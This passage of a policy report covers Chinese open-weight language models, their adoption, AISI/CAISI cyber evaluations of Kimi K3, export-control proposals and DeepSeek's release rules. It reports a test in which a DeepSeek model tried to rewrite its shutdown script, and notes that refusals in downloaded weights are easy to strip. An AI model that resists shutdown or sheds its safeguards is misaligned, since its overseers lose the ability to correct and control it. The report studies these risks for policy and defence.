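Jin and colleagues looked for this effect in GitHub "forks", the copies developers make of a project to work on themselves. Around major American policy announcements, including new chip controls, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for Chinese language-model projects and by 0.012 for American ones. The pattern fits the theory, but other events could have produced it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT a month after the United States imposed its chip controls of October 2022 and did not offer the service in China, so Chinese developers would have wanted alternatives anyway. Chip controls also can't explain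 why Meta, which had plenty of chips, published Llama before most Chinese companies released competitive models.

Low prices explain the models' spread better than they explain why companies published them. Luong reports that in January 2026 Moonshot charged about $1.20 per million tokens (small pieces of text) for Kimi K2.5, while OpenAI charged $4.81 for GPT-5.2, which scored the same on a combined measure of ability. According to The Star, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase cut its AI spending to nearly half its peak after making two Chinese models default options for its engineers. Government subsidies for AI users have helped make Chinese models cheap, but so have efficient designs and Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software.

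The effect is clearest on OpenRouter, an online marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. Chinese models' share of the tokens that American companies used there rose from 4.5% in the first half of 2025 to more than 30% in every week from early February to July 2026. In one week that August, Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) counted 34 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 9 trillion for American ones. Developers on OpenRouter are unusually sensitive to price, and the figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Most OpenRouter developers pay another company to run the model instead of downloading it. Open weights still help them, because any cloud company can offer the same model and compete on price.

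In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation could help explain how these companies caught up so quickly, but not why they published their models, since a company can distil a model and keep the weights to itself.

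## What safety questions do open weights raise, and how has China answered them?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban customers, add filters or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses this control over every copy that people download. If the model later turns out to be good at something dangerous, the company can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one.

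Downloading a model also makes its safeguards easier to remove. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and many also run separate filters that check what goes in and out. The filters stay on the developer's servers, so people who download the weights don't get them. They do get the trained refusals, but these are often easy to reverse, as researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explain in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

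Filters can affect how a model itself behaves, as well as how people misuse it. In November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script much more often without the provider's safeguards than with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The article does not describe how the test worked, so it is hard to say how the model would behave in ordinary use.

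### How much can the models help an attacker?

The best public evidence concerns cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

In one test, the evaluators measured how far a model could get towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

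The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone gave it initial access. They had no evidence that it could break into a well-defended company. The way K3 was hosted limited them to a few tests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks, so a criminal would have had little need to remove them.

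Defenders can prepare during the months it takes open models to catch up with closed ones. Before K3 came out, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. The best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, although the Claude model got further. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adjust its setup to suit them.

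AISI concludes that defenders have only a short time before today's most advanced cyber abilities may be available without the same safeguards. It repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should invest in basic security and use AI in their defences.

### The case for openness

Open weights also have safety benefits. Some safety research requires access to the weights, and a hospital or bank can run an open model without sending its data to the developer. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, argues that testing a model costs far less than training one. If the weights are public, many more research institutes and governments can check a developer's safety claims.

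Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, used a similar argument in June 2025 to call for lighter rules. According to chinapolicy, Fu thinks that a community of developers finds flaws faster than one company can, and that regulators should not copy rules written for closed models. Fu would classify open models by risk and divide responsibility among developers, hosting platforms, companies that deploy the models and users. Alibaba publishes Qwen and would benefit from lighter rules. The argument is also stronger for finding flaws than for fixing them, because a criminal has no reason to install the corrected version.

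Another argument is that attackers will get a similar model anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whom a developer delays by keeping weights private. A hostile state might steal the weights, distil the model or find a foreign substitute. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project has fewer options, so secrecy may delay the defender longer than the attacker.

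Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. The chance that a member of a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). Immediate release helps only those who would still be waiting, so that probability is also the fraction of the model's full benefit that release adds for the group at that time. After one year, it is about 39% for skilled attackers and 50% for defenders. Release therefore adds more for defenders if the model is at least 78% as useful to them as to attackers.

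Amateur attackers have almost no way of finding a substitute for a withheld model, so releasing it gives them nearly the full benefit, and nobody can take the weights back afterwards. Giving selected defenders the model early is a compromise, but they gain a head start only if they finish installing their protections before the public release and before skilled attackers find a substitute. Commey compares controlled access, early access for defenders, and open release with and without default safeguards, and finds that each is the best policy under some assumptions. The comparison uses illustrative rates, so it cannot settle whether Moonshot should have published Kimi K3. It does show what a regulator would need to estimate, especially how soon each group could find a substitute and how many new attackers a release would create.

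### What the CAC controls

The CAC's rules for public generative AI services date from August 2023. By the end of 2025, companies had registered 748 services and 435 applications, according to chinapolicy. More than half of each were registered in 2025. An application must display the name and registration number of the model it uses.

The registration requirement applies to public services, so it does not cover a developer that only uploads a model's weights. It also does not cover a company abroad that downloads the model and offers it to foreign customers.

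The CAC has more influence over Chinese hosting sites. Its "Qinglang" (clear and bright) enforcement campaigns, which originally targeted online content, now also cover open-source communities. It can penalise a site that fails to verify users' identities, prepare for emergencies or promptly remove problematic datasets and models. After a site removes a model, people still have the copies they downloaded, and the model may still be available on Hugging Face.

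### The October 2026 export proposal

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The ministries invited comments until 15 November.

Xinhua reports that 14 of the 40, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code, would be banned from export. The other 26, including AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, would need a licence.

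The licence requirement would also apply to some large models. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gives a threshold of 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. Yuyuan Tantian mentions two more criteria, more than 10²⁶ calculations and abilities among the world's top ten, but does not explain whether a model has to meet one criterion or all of them. The ministries would also ban exports of models of any size trained on what China classes as "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data".

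Open models would get easier treatment. The proposal excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. A MOFCOM spokesperson promised automatic licences for new open releases, which companies would receive almost as soon as they declared the export. An automatic licence presumably could not cover technology on the banned list.

Until the new catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies. This applies when they:

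- transfer ownership to someone abroad;
- license the technology for use abroad;
- come under foreign ownership or control;
- receive a specific instruction from MOFCOM to register.

Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must give details of the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October and gone on to release models openly and license them abroad.

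The spokesperson said the ministries wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But under an automatic licence, officials are notified of a release without assessing its risks case by case. A company could publish a powerful model worldwide on an automatic licence, yet need an ordinary one to install the same model privately for a single foreign bank. If the only aim were to prevent misuse, it would make more sense to control publication more strictly than private installation. The proposal is more consistent with wanting to help Chinese open models spread while keeping track of unpublished technology.

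### How the rules would apply to Kimi

*Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which is above the reported threshold. Moonshot released K3's weights in July, before the proposal, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's in November, after registration had begun. The table shows how each would likely be treated, assuming K3.1 Pro also meets the criteria.

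| Case | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Published weights of Kimi K3 | Outside the controls, because they are already public |
| Release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | Registration before release; an automatic licence if the new catalogue is in force |
| Foreign customer uses either model through an API, which sends requests to Moonshot's servers | Outside the controls |
| Foreign customer installs the published weights on its own servers | Outside the controls for K3; Moonshot's registration or licence for the release would probably cover K3.1 Pro |
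| Moonshot installs an unpublished model that meets the criteria on a foreign customer's servers | Registration for now; an ordinary export licence later |
| Moonshot runs the unpublished model on its own cloud abroad | Registration may apply for now; an automatic licence later |

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released K3's weights under a custom licence. Lawyers could dispute whether a licence with special conditions counts as "open source", and therefore whether the exclusion applies to K3. The exclusion also covers only what is public, so Moonshot could still need a licence to sell its unpublished training methods to a foreign company.

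The controls don't cover API access because the model stays on the developer's servers, so foreign users who only want answers from a Chinese model would notice little change. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports the exemption for API access.

### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek published its own conditions for releasing weights on 3 December 2026. It now approves hosted services and downloadable weights separately, so it could offer a model on its website without releasing the weights. ChinaTechNews describes the policy as the first in China specifically for open-weight releases of the most advanced models.

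DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself without permission. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek rates each area separately, so a model with ordinary overall scores can still get the highest risk rating in one area.

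| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's "red lines", measures to reduce risk, consideration of a phased release and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Documented evidence that the model is safely below the red lines, and approval by the ethics committee |

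Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek also tests the model without the filters that its website uses, which makes the results more relevant to people who download the model.

In July 2026, a DeepSeek model with Kimi K3's cyber abilities would probably have been at L2, since K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best American models. Once K3's weights were public, a model slightly weaker than K3 would have dropped to L1. As in Commey's work on substitutes, the reasoning is that a new release adds little risk if people can already download something better. But the standard loosens each time a competitor publishes a stronger model. If several companies adopted it, each could justify releasing a model slightly more capable than the others, and these small increases could add up to a large one.

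The red lines should limit this at L2 and L3, but DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. Each model's documentation must describe the risks DeepSeek assessed and why it decided to publish the model, but DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. The ethics committee, which has at least seven members, is also DeepSeek's own. Unlike MOFCOM's automatic licence, the policy makes an open release depend on what the model can do, but it does not bind Moonshot or Alibaba.

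### Could Beijing still restrict open weights?

President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that countries should encourage open source and sharing. His next point was about being aware of risks and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better protection against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, therefore disagrees with observers who took Xi's remark on open source as a commitment to open weights whatever the risks. Webster traces the wording on openness to a 2017 national AI plan, which predates today's language models, and concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and security.

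Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown. The authorities already monitor the platforms a protest movement would need to organise, and the hardware to run the most capable models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. A cyber threat to China's own interests seems a more likely trigger. Officials could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster infers that they did not consider the risks of those models unacceptable.

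Forecasts from 2026 differ mainly on how soon that might change. In July, Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, said that China might come to see open models as too dangerous to release as they approached the abilities of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own (quoted in Shen, 2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* described private talks led by MOFCOM, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but no longer assumed that companies would publish every new one. After the October proposal, Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so.

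The proposal supports Thorbecke's view, since the ministries chose automatic licences over keeping models in China. It doesn't refute Witzke's forecast, which depends on open models becoming much better at cyberattacks than K3 was in July. If that happens, officials will already have a registration system and a list of controlled technologies, and could replace automatic licences with case-by-case decisions.

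### MIIT's part in safety

MIIT works on AI safety through technical standards. Its plan for an AI standards committee includes standards for identifying and preventing risks, protecting data and reviewing the ethics of AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the ministry, would run the secretariat, and experts from companies and universities would sit on the committee. The plan relies on training and guidance to get companies to adopt the standards and does not give the committee power to stop a release.

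Xie Shaofeng, the OpenAtom Foundation's chair, has also called for stronger safety standards covering product security, algorithm ethics and data privacy, according to chinapolicy. The foundation is helping to write the draft standard for model platforms, which could be a practical place for these requirements.

MIIT has no documented role in deciding whether a company may publish a model's weights. MOFCOM's spokesperson said departments responsible for the relevant industries had helped assess the proposed additions to the export catalogue. MIIT was probably one of them, because it oversees software and electronics, but the spokesperson did not name it.
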